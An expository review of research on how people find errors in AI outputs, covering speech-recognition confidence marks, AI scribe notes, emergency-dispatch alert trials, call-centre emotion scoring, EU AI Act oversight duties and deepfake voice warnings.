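Training people only on errors could make them reject everything. Müller compared his results with a 2021 study and found that accuracy on fake clips barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. People became more suspicious but no better at detecting fakes. A course for clinicians or call-centre staff should therefore include both right and wrong outputs, all with fluent explanations, and then test people on recordings they have not heard.

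## Finding errors in transcripts and clinical notes

A three-minute transcript may contain 430 correct words and 35 wrong ones, whereas a screening score is either right or wrong. The user has to find and correct the errors without changing the correct words. Doctors have the same task with AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on these programs, found that the documents agreed most clearly that clinicians should verify the note, but differed on which errors clinicians should be able to detect.

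### Confidence marks and evidence links

Confidence marks underline or colour the words that the recogniser scored below a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.70, the display would mark a "fifteen" that scored 0.55. The marks show the reader which words are doubtful, but not whether noise, an accent or a similar-sounding word lowered the score. They also miss wrong words with high scores, and most displays cannot mark a dropped word, because it has no score.

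An evidence link connects a sentence in a note to the passage of transcript or audio presented as its support. A doctor who doubts the sentence "Stopped ramipril in March" can click on it and hear what the patient said. As an explanation, the link helps with checking grounding but does not establish faithfulness, because the software may write the sentence first and look for a matching passage afterwards. It also cannot help with a fact missing from the note, since there is no sentence to click on.

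### Measuring how well people find errors

The main measure is the share of errors found, which requires a complete list of the errors. Researchers can make this list by comparing the text with a careful human transcript or by inserting errors themselves. They also need to count how much correct text people wrongly change, because someone who retypes every marked word may add mistakes while removing others. The time taken should include time spent replaying the audio.

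Researchers should also report separately the share of errors found in marked passages and the share found in unmarked passages. For the group that works without marks, they can split the errors by where the marks would have appeared, so that they compare both groups on the same kinds of error.

In this invented example, a set of transcripts contains 100 errors, and the recogniser marks 60 of them:

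| | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 errors in marked passages | 48 (80%) | 54 (90%) |
| 40 errors in unmarked passages | 32 (80%) | 26 (65%) |
| All 100 errors | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

The marks help people find six more of the marked errors, but people miss six more of the others, so the total stays the same. The harm may still change. Suppose that one in ten marked errors is serious, compared with three in ten unmarked ones. Without marks, people miss 12 marked and 8 unmarked errors, of which about 3.6 are serious:

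12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.6

With marks, they miss 6 and 14, of which about 4.8 are serious:

6 × 0.1 + 14 × 0.3 = 4.8

### The 2008 underlining experiment

In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008), sixteen people read short paragraphs aloud to a recogniser, which got about 8.5 per cent of the words wrong. The original text then disappeared, and they clicked on every mistake they could find in the recogniser's version. The software corrected each one at once, so the measured time didn't include typing. Everyone did 20 paragraphs with underlining and 20 without. The underlining was a deeper red for less certain words, and a gap in the text showed where the recogniser might have dropped a word.

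| | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 81% | 84% |
| Visibly underlined errors found | 81% | 92% |
| Other errors found | 82% | 71% |
| Average number of clicks on correct text | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Time per paragraph | 9.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

Only the improvement for visibly underlined errors was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The fall for the other errors was equally large but not significant (p = 0.085), although the abstract presents it as a finding. Vertanen and Kristensson split the errors into these two groups only after finding no overall benefit. They think it plausible that participants trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words. The data fit that explanation, since both kinds of error were about equally easy to find without underlining, but a larger study would need to confirm it.

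The averages imply that the recogniser visibly underlined roughly 60 per cent of its errors. The overall effect of marks depends on this share:

change in errors found = share marked × gain on marked errors − share unmarked × loss on unmarked errors

With a gain and a loss of 11 points each, marking 60 per cent of the errors gives

0.60 × 11 − 0.40 × 11 ≈ 2 points,

close to the three-point difference in the experiment. At 50 per cent the benefit would disappear, and below that the marks would do harm.

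The participants had also just read and spoken the text, so they knew what it should say. A secretary correcting someone else's dictation has only the recording and the context, and might depend more on the marks.

### Newer recognisers and their confidence scores

The 2008 recogniser combined a model of speech sounds with a separate model of which words tend to follow one another. Most current systems use a single neural network that converts sound to text. They make fewer errors, but the kind of error is also different. The network predicts each piece of the transcript from the audio and the preceding pieces, so it can produce a fluent phrase that nobody said, particularly when the audio contains little information.

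Speech recognisers have become more accurate, but their confidence scores are still a poor way to mark errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine current recognisers on 90 English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, the scores picked out only 36 to 64 per cent of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and only 41 to 55 per cent of the words they picked out were wrong. These figures overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because nobody can know the best threshold before correcting the transcript, and the analysis excluded 7,489 dropped words that had no score. Modern neural networks also tend to be overconfident, and research the paper reviews suggests that their scores become less reliable as transcripts get worse.

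If people reacted to marks as they did in 2008, marking about half of a recogniser's errors would bring almost no benefit. Kuhn and colleagues found almost no benefit when 36 German speakers corrected three transcripts made by Whisper, a widely used recogniser. With no words underlined, participants removed 47 per cent of the errors. They removed 48 per cent when about 4 per cent of the words had a wavy red underline, and 45 per cent when 13 to 21 per cent did. None of these differences was significant. Participants worked while the audio played and could not replay it, so the result applies best to live correction.

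With the sparser marks, the odds that a participant changed an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. With the denser marks, the association was not significant. The underlining may not explain the result for the sparser marks, because the analysis compares different errors within one version of the display, and the underlined errors may have been more obvious anyway. The 2008 experiment avoided that problem by splitting the errors in the same way for both conditions. Eighteen people preferred the sparser marks and 16 preferred no marks. Of the 16 participants who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore it.

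### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

A deaf reader of live captions usually can't replay a doubtful word as a hearing editor can. If a word is marked as uncertain, she can discount it, guess from context or ask the speaker to repeat it. False marks are therefore more disruptive for her than for an editor, because each may interrupt a conversation. But if an error reads fluently and isn't marked, she may have no reason to ask.

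In *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) studied captions that mark uncertain words in one-to-one meetings with hearing people. Their participants liked italics, underlining, and bold yellow text for these words, but according to Kuhn and colleagues, some preferred captions without marks after trying both. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), deaf and hard-of-hearing students who helped to design captions chose a red squiggly line because they knew it from word processors. That familiarity could mislead them, because a spellchecker underlines words it doesn't recognise, whereas a speech recogniser's mistakes are usually correctly spelled words.

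Some designers instead highlight the words that are probably right, so that readers can build the meaning from them. Kuhn and colleagues cite one study in which this improved readers' confidence and comprehension, and another in which colour-coded text had no significant benefit. In a third study, people were very interested in the idea beforehand but then found it neither useful nor disruptive.

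These results cover preference and understanding but do not show whether readers noticed particular errors. A caption study could measure this by planting errors in the captions of a scripted conversation and counting how often readers ask about wrong words, ask about correct words, and act on something the speaker never said. Hearing participants with the sound turned off would be a poor substitute because they lack experience following conversations through captions.

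Blind users can hear a synthetic voice read the transcript but cannot see an underline. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested a voice that slowed down where the recogniser's confidence was low. People detected 12 per cent more errors, in relative terms, than when the voice read everything slowly, and they took 11 per cent less time. Most visual marks have helped less, perhaps because a listener cannot skip the doubtful part.

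### Errors in AI-written notes

An AI scribe adds a second source of error, because a language model turns the transcript into a note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians at a Dutch-speaking clinic describe a scribe that turned the drug name pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). A cardiologist would notice that mistake. The same clinic found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. This error is harder to catch, because the line is grammatical and could belong in a real note.

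*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 per cent had at least one verified error. Before counting a suspected error, the researchers had two AI models try to refute it, and two clinicians checked samples. Omissions made up 23 per cent of the errors, compared with 54 to 86 per cent in three earlier audits by people. Fox and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the audits counted errors.

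How much an evidence link could help depends on the error. The first two errors in the table come from the audit. The third is the kind studied in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into simulated consultations in Spanish and English to see whether they would appear in the notes. The last two columns are inferences about what a doctor would find, not experimental results.

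| Error in the note | Where the link would probably lead | What the doctor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination recorded for a telephone consultation | The patient describing symptoms | The mismatch, from the linked passage alone |
| Treatment recorded as given after the clinician had withdrawn it | The clinician proposing the treatment | The mistake, but only by reading on to the withdrawal |
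| Interpreter's mistranslation | The interpreter's words | Apparent confirmation, unless she understands the patient |
| Missing allergy | Nowhere | Nothing |

In the second and third cases, a link could increase over-trust because the passage it opens seems to support the sentence. A longer passage might show that the clinician withdrew the treatment, but it would take longer to read.

Links also help only if doctors open them. At ten seconds per link, fully checking a 30-sentence note would take five minutes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, reports an average of 4.5 minutes for editing a whole draft. Most doctors would therefore open only a few links, probably for sentences that already looked odd, and might never check an invented sentence that reads fluently.

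### What clinicians catch

Most trials of AI scribes do not measure whether doctors find errors in the drafts. HealthDay (2025) describes a typical trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual method. The main outcome was time spent writing notes, and the secondary outcomes included burnout. Such a trial can show that a scribe saves time, but doctors save the most time when they sign drafts without reading them. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes training for junior doctors who use scribes, concludes that the published evidence shows neither that reviewers are competent at checking drafts nor that they do check them.

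Records of editing are only slightly more informative. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the notes and found 94.7 per cent free of significant errors, but that figure cannot account for errors they overlooked. In a sample of 960 notes, 14.9 per cent entered the patient record unedited, and the editing data do not show whether those notes needed no changes or were never read. On average, individual physicians changed between 1.9 and 69.3 per cent of the scribe's words, and this wide range probably reflects their editing habits as well as the scribe's errors.

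Surveys also miss errors that users don't notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, and 44 per cent of 141 current users said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of their AI-written documentation.

People can catch most errors in some settings. *For the record* cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, though many mistakes in such notes look out of place. Physicians did worse in a planted-error study by Biro and others, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and found omissions about as often as factual mistakes. They were not reviewing scribes' notes, so their rate on those could be higher or lower.

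*CARE*, by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), includes the most relevant test of an aid for checking AI-written summaries. Its software puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on important source sentences that the summary may have left out. Blue flags can therefore reveal omissions, which evidence links miss. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. With the source beside the summary, they highlighted anything important that was missing and edited the text. Only 30 of the reviews involved consultation transcripts, and the rest involved hospital records.

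| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The abstract reports an increase to 79.0 per cent, but that figure counts an omission as found whenever the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The published averages imply that clinicians highlighted roughly two-thirds of the flagged omissions and half of the unflagged ones. Bedi and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the condition without flags, so readers cannot tell whether the flags drew attention away from the other omissions.

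Finding more omissions did not lead to better summaries. In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 points, with or without flags. Clinicians also edited flagged unsupported sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51 per cent compared with 58 per cent), so the flags probably do not explain the higher share in the table. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and had little use for the annotations.

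The errors in this study were not planted. The study used GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to select the source sentences that a good summary should contain, with one human-written summary as a guide. By this standard, only 17.7 per cent of the omission flags were correct, but the figure for the clinicians' own highlights was no higher, at 15.2 per cent. Both figures may be low partly because the clinicians' views of what was important differed from the model's selections. Two clinicians who labelled a sample of consultation transcripts also disagreed fairly often about omissions.

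### A test of evidence links

CARE tested flags rather than evidence links, and studies that compare how well clinicians detect errors with and without such links are hard to find. Such a study could use the core experiment for reliance, with individual errors in place of whole outputs. Both groups would need the full transcript and audio, so that the comparison measures the value of the links and not access to the source. Researchers should log which links people open and report results separately for errors that the linked passage contradicts, errors that it seems to support, and omissions. If clinicians with links find more of the contradicted errors but miss more omissions, the links had the same effect as the underlining in 2008.

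Planting the errors takes care. To build a set of notes with known errors for testing AI reviewers, Fox and colleagues first examined 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A study that treated these notes as error-free would count some of its participants' correct edits as mistakes. Omissions were the hardest errors to plant because notes repeat information. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44 per cent of the attempts failed, usually because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

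Their results also suggest a check that could be used alongside links. AI reviewers that judged a note as a whole were poor at detecting omissions. They did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and checked each one against the note. One version flagged 24.6 per cent of notes with a planted omission and 2.7 per cent of intact notes, and each flag named the fact judged missing. A doctor can check a flag such as "penicillin allergy not recorded" in seconds. But about three-quarters of the notes with an omission would carry no flag, and a trial would have to measure whether doctors read those notes less carefully than they would without the software.

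## Trials with emergency dispatchers and call-centre staff

Participants in a laboratory test have agreed to judge a set of outputs, expect some to be wrong and lose a few cents at most when they miss one. An emergency dispatcher has a caller on the line, so any time she spends on an explanation is taken from the call. The cardiac arrests she is listening for are rare, at about one emergency call in 150 in Copenhagen. After months with the same alert, she has formed habits, such as glancing at it and carrying on. She is also responsible if she sends no ambulance and the patient dies. A trial at work includes all of these conditions, but researchers can't plant errors in real emergencies, so they can study only the ones the system makes.

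### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at the Copenhagen emergency medical service, where nurses and paramedics answer about 130,000 calls a year. The software transcribed each call live and, every second, estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. If the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but those who accepted it were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once.

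The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 and randomised calls rather than dispatchers. It included only calls in which the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest. The software displayed the alert in about half of these calls and only recorded its time in the rest. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had suppressed one or detected nothing. The researchers later checked a national registry to see which patients had actually had a cardiac arrest.

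| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests in the analysis | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

None of the differences was significant. The paper reports P = .15 for recognition, but its printed counts give about .23, and one of its tables has 93.7 per cent instead of 93.1. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion. The counts are compatible with effects from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

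Blomberg and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a 10-percentage-point improvement in recognising cardiac arrests, because the model had outperformed dispatchers by that much on past recordings. But dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

Across all 169,049 calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests and the model recognised 85.0 per cent. The dispatchers' figure was higher in the trial, probably because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which tended to be easier to recognise. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that the model and the dispatchers missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer. An alert can't help dispatchers with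 arrests that the model also misses.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did but raised far more false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that were right, was 17.8 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for dispatchers' suspicions. The model's value is low because arrests are so rare. In 10,000 calls, about 66 patients have an arrest. The model detects 56 of them and wrongly flags 2.6 per cent of the other 9,934 calls, or about 258. Dispatchers recognise 51 arrests and wrongly suspect about 40.

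The 17.8 per cent figure still overstates how much an alert should change a dispatcher's mind, because it includes calls in which she already suspects an arrest. What matters to her is how often the alert is right when she disagrees with it. The paper does not report this, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the arrests in the analysis. They also received, or would have received, 1,519 false alerts on calls for which they did not send the full cardiac-arrest response. Among calls that dispatchers had not treated as an arrest, the alert was therefore right in about

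54 / (54 + 1,519) ≈ 3 per cent

of cases. The estimate is rough because recognising an arrest and sending a full response are slightly different measures, and because some of these dispatchers had seen the alert and others had not. Even so, a dispatcher who had listened to the caller and disagreed with the software was nearly always right.

The dispatcher may still be wrong to ignore an alert. Following every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. A city with ambulances to spare might accept that. A dispatcher can also ask again whether the patient is awake and breathing, which takes far fewer resources. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) write in *To explain or not to explain?* that the protocol required this after an alert.

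Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues write that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had followed the alerts, but 32 of those were in the group whose alerts the software suppressed.

### What the trial could not measure

The trial compared an alert with no alert. No group received an explanation of the alert, so the trial can't show whether one would have helped.

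The trial's main result also can't show over-reliance, which in this setting means treating a false alert as a real arrest, because the researchers excluded false alerts after randomisation. The exclusion suits the question they asked, since dispatchers can only recognise arrests that happened. Of the 5,242 randomised calls, the researchers excluded 4,283 that turned out not to be confirmed arrests and another 305 for other reasons, such as repeat calls about the same patient or resuscitation that had begun before the call, which left 654.

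The trial's records may still contain the answer. The software showed 2,122 of the false alerts and suppressed 2,161. Dispatchers sent a full response to about 65 per cent of these calls overall, but the paper doesn't report the two groups separately. If they sent it more often when the alert was visible, the alert caused the difference. Some patients, such as those with a severe stroke, would have needed a full response anyway, but randomisation should have spread them evenly between the groups.

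A new trial could answer both questions with three arms:

- In the first, the software suppresses the alert and records when it would have appeared.
- In the second, the dispatcher sees the alert alone, which is the output-only condition.
- In the third, she sees the alert with the two or three phrases from the call that raised the probability most.

The analysis would include every call with an alert, true or false. It would compare across arms how often and how quickly dispatchers recognised real arrests, and how often they sent a full response to false alerts. The difference between the first two arms is the effect of the alert, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the reasons. The software should also record whether the dispatcher had already identified an arrest when the alert appeared, which would serve as her unaided judgement.

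False alerts are so common that the trial could measure over-reliance fairly quickly. Detecting a rise in full responses from 65 to 70 per cent would take about 1,400 false alerts in each arm, and Copenhagen produced enough for three such arms in 16 months. Real arrests are much rarer. Detecting an improvement in recognition from 93 to 96 per cent would take about 900 arrests in each arm, or 2,700 in total. Copenhagen supplied 654 in 16 months, while its servers missed a quarter of all calls. Even without server failures, one city would need more than four years, so several cities would have to take part. The design effect, from repeated decisions by the same dispatchers, would raise the required numbers further.

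Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of randomising by call. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they could learn from the alerts and do better on calls without them. Giving reasons for the alerts would make this more likely, because a dispatcher who has seen "making a snoring noise" highlighted several times may start listening for it. Researchers could assign each dispatcher to receive alerts either with or without reasons, and randomly suppress a third of the alerts in both groups. If the dispatchers who usually see reasons also do better than the other group when alerts are suppressed, they have learned from the reasons.

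### Did this tool need explanations?

The debate began with *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), which assessed the Copenhagen tool. According to Amann and colleagues, it identified the lack of explanations as an ethical problem and a possible reason why dispatchers did not follow the alerts. They took up that question in four workshops. Two of the paper's authors, Blomberg and Christensen, had developed the tool and run the trial.

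The argument for explanations is that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or dismiss it. If the screen showed the phrases behind the alert, she might notice that a remark she had passed over had become important, or that the software had reacted to something irrelevant. She is also likely to be legally liable for the decision. Amann and colleagues go further and argue that without explanations, such a tool drives the decision rather than supporting it, because it gives the dispatcher nothing to weigh.

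Skeptics of explanations argue that clinicians use many tools they do not understand, and that thorough testing matters more. Phrases highlighted as an explanation also might not reflect what the model relied on, because the usual methods for explaining a neural network only approximate it. Extra information can also make errors harder to notice. The viewpoint article *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* notes that emergencies leave little time for detailed explanations, and recommends simple, meaningful information instead.

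Amann and colleagues conclude that whether a tool should include explanations depends on the tool, its users and the time they have. They would include explanations that were valid and easy to understand, but they oppose a law requiring them for every system.

Part of this debate rests on Amann and colleagues' claim that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, which the trial does not establish. Dispatchers recognised 93 per cent of the arrests for which they saw an alert, and the trial paper does not report how many alerts they followed. The alerts made little difference to their speed. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the software suppressed one. This does not necessarily mean that they ignored the software, because they may have reached the same conclusion from the caller's words.

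Hildt found no empirical study of why the alerts had so little effect. She considers it plausible that poor communication, too little training and a lack of trust played a part, and mentions the many false alerts as another possible cause. Better explanations would address only some of these possible causes.

Explanations might help most when the model mishears a caller. Hildt reports that the Danish language model had difficulty with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish. If the alert quoted a phrase the caller had never said, the dispatcher could dismiss the alert immediately. But a correctly transcribed phrase, like the true remarks in the dementia example, could make the dispatcher trust the alert too much. For example, "He's not responding" describes a man whose heart has stopped, but also one who has fainted or taken an overdose.

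### Newer studies in dispatch centres

*Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review of the field, found that prospective evaluations of dispatch tools were uncommon. A second randomised trial has since appeared, although its software analyses typed notes, not speech. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres at times when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. In half of these situations, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was not, and dispatchers could click on it for more information.

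The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs were the most worrying when the crew measured them on arrival. Dispatchers with the tool were right in 68.3 per cent of 660 situations, and those without it in 62.5 per cent of 585. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 per cent of the time. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in their procedure for filling in missing data could make it non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis.

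Unlike the Copenhagen trial, this one included the situations in which the tool was wrong, so its result reflects any harm from following bad advice as well as the benefit of following good advice.

The tool substantially changed Swedish dispatchers' decisions. They chose the patient with the highest risk score 80.9 per cent of the time when they could see its recommendation and 54.0 per cent when they could not. Some may have tried to get a recommendation after the software had assigned them to work without one. The researchers discarded 350 randomisations because no ambulance had left before the next comparison, and 200 of these were in the control group.

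A tool can therefore influence dispatchers without giving reasons for its advice. Differences in the task may explain much of the contrast with Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers had to send the ambulance to someone, so following the tool did not require an extra one. They also had time to confer with the nurses who had taken the calls, and the tool always recommended one of the patients they were considering.

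The colour of the mark had almost no effect on whether dispatchers followed the tool. They followed 81.7 per cent of its confident recommendations, marked red, and 80.3 per cent of the others, marked orange. Always following the tool would have made them right 78.5 per cent of the time when the mark was red and 67.4 per cent when it was orange. In the laboratory study of spoken answers, a confidence figure improved people's decisions more than any explanation did. The Swedish dispatchers may not have noticed the colour, understood it or believed it. The trial does not show which, and it had no group that saw the recommendation without the colour.

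If the dispatchers had always followed the tool's advice, their accuracy would have risen from 68.3 to 72.2 per cent. The researchers calculated this after the trial, assuming that the tool's advice would have been equally good for the patients whom dispatchers had some reason to treat differently.

Most work on other emergencies has not yet involved dispatchers. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested a Norwegian model on 2,980 past calls. The model combines a transcript of the call with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. It detected 81.0 per cent of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6 per cent of other calls. It also identified 9 of 14 strokes that the emergency centre had missed, but ruled out stroke in only 9 of 41 calls in which operators had wrongly suspected one.

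False alerts would be an even greater problem here than in Copenhagen. Strokes made up 23 per cent of the test calls, but they are a far smaller share of the calls a centre receives. The emergency centre in Bergen takes about 56,000 medical calls a year, and the study's records suggest that roughly 415 of them are the first contact for a stroke. At the reported accuracy, the model would detect about 336 of these and raise more than 11,000 false alerts, so only about 3 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Iversen and colleagues had not yet tuned the threshold but plan to. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more strokes.

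Explanations might be more useful in dispatch tasks that allow more time. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) studies dispatchers who assign emergency vehicles using software that does not analyse speech. It concludes that transparency and users' trust are critical to introducing such tools successfully.

### Emotion scores in customer-service centres

Customer-service centres use speech analysis to score callers' moods, prompt agents during a call and grade calls afterwards. Evidence that a system can produce such scores does not show that they help agents or supervisors.

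Macary, Tahon and colleagues (2023), in *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition*, provide evidence of the first kind. They used 303 real calls to French-speaking call centres for companies such as insurers, energy suppliers and travel agencies. Three people continuously rated how satisfied or frustrated each caller sounded, and the model learned to predict their average rating every quarter of a second. They measured accuracy with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the predictions match the ratings perfectly and about 0 when they are no better than chance. One version of the model scored between 0.873 and 0.911, depending only on the random numbers used to start training.

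As with most emotion labels, these figures measure agreement with listeners, not how the callers felt. The researchers also chose calls with varied pitch and either positive or negative wording, to limit the number with little emotion. A call centre would run the system on every call, and it might do worse on the flat and neutral ones.

Callers' words predicted satisfaction much better than the sound of their voices did, and adding the sound to the words brought no clear benefit. This suggests that a call-centre display should quote what the caller said, such as "this is the third time I've called", before showing anything about pitch. The experiments on acted emotion could not have revealed the advantage of words because they used neutral sentences. Macary and colleagues looked for words that could explain the model's performance, but their stated contributions do not include testing those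 words with agents or supervisors.

The study also has a tie to industry, because Macary worked for both a university and Allo-Media, a French company that supplied the transcripts. This does not make the results wrong, and the paper is unusually open about how much they vary. Still, an outside group should replicate them before a buyer relies on them.

A company may report that calls became shorter or customers happier after it introduced live coaching or automatic call scoring. Even if the system caused the change, the result would not show whether agents recognised its mistakes. For example, agents might apologise whenever the system prompted them, which could please most callers but irritate those it had misjudged.

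A fairer test would have supervisors review recorded calls, some with wrong scores. One group would see only the score, and another would also see the phrases it was based on. Callers could rate their own frustration right after the call, which would give a better reference than another listener's opinion. The test would mainly measure how often supervisors marked an agent down because of a wrong score. Reasons are more practical for supervisors, who can replay a call, than for an agent in mid-conversation.

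### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes the voice. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a call centre may not track its agents' anger from their voices, but the ban does not cover tracking the anger of customers.

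The ban therefore covers a coaching tool that tells an agent she sounds impatient, however good its explanation. The tool may tell her that the caller sounds impatient if it analyses only the caller. This is technically feasible, as the calls in Macary and colleagues' study had a separate channel for each speaker, and the researchers discarded the agents' side. The guidelines also exclude the analysis of written text from the ban. It is less clear whether that exclusion covers a transcript of an agent's speech, which matters because words can reveal so much about mood.

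The Act classes several permitted uses as high-risk, including emotion recognition, systems that evaluate workers' performance, and systems that assess and classify emergency calls. A developer must design a high-risk system so that a person can interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

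These duties were due to begin for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

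The Act does not prescribe a heat map, a list of phrases or any other form of explanation, which is close to what Amann and colleagues wanted. It requires that people be able to interpret and override an output, but having an override button does not show that anyone uses it at the right moments. A reliance experiment with the dispatchers or supervisors themselves would test whether they do.

### Warnings about fake voices

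Call-centre staff may also receive warnings that a caller's voice is computer-generated. In Müller's study, the largest of how well people detect fake voices without a warning, participants correctly identified 71.2 per cent of fake clips and 64.1 per cent of real ones.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Listeners identified only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial services, which fraudsters can easily obtain. Overall accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0 per cent in the first five rounds to 71.0 per cent after more than 15, then levelled off. The game showed listeners the right answer after every clip, which an agent on a real call would not get. The participants were volunteers who knew that many of the clips were fake, so they were probably more alert than an agent taking an ordinary call. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and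 whose system was among those in the study.

The study's detector was 94.5 per cent accurate overall. According to the abstract, its accuracy stayed above that level in all conditions, but the detailed results show lower accuracy for two families of voice generator: 83.7 per cent for those built on language models and 84.7 per cent for those based on diffusion, which produces sound by gradually removing noise. Listeners also had difficulty with the language-model voices, identifying 65.9 per cent of them. If agents tend to miss the same voices as a detector, they are a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

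Researchers disagree about how often people and detectors fail on different fakes. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier game-based study in which they tended to fail on similar kinds of fake. Müller cites work by Warren and others in which their errors were complementary. Both findings could be true of different generators. Explained warnings would be most useful where people can hear signs of a fake that the detector misses.

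Most callers are honest, so false warnings would be as common a problem in call centres as in emergency dispatch. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 callers to a bank use a fake voice, and that the detector correctly classifies 94.5 per cent of both real and fake voices. It catches nine of the ten fakes but also flags about 550 honest callers, so fewer than 2 per cent of its warnings are correct. Agents relying on their own hearing would suspect nearly 3,600 honest callers if they performed like Müller's participants. An explanation would mainly have to help agents clear the honest callers the detector had flagged.

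The available tests do not show whether explanations can do this. The raters in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* knew that every clip was fake. PITCH also included real voices, but it gave participants the system's classification and reason together, so the effect of the reason alone is unknown.

*Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) presents a course that teaches students which features of spoken English to listen for in suspected fakes. A warning that includes an explanation could name the same features. According to the 2026 survey, short training of this kind helps only modestly.

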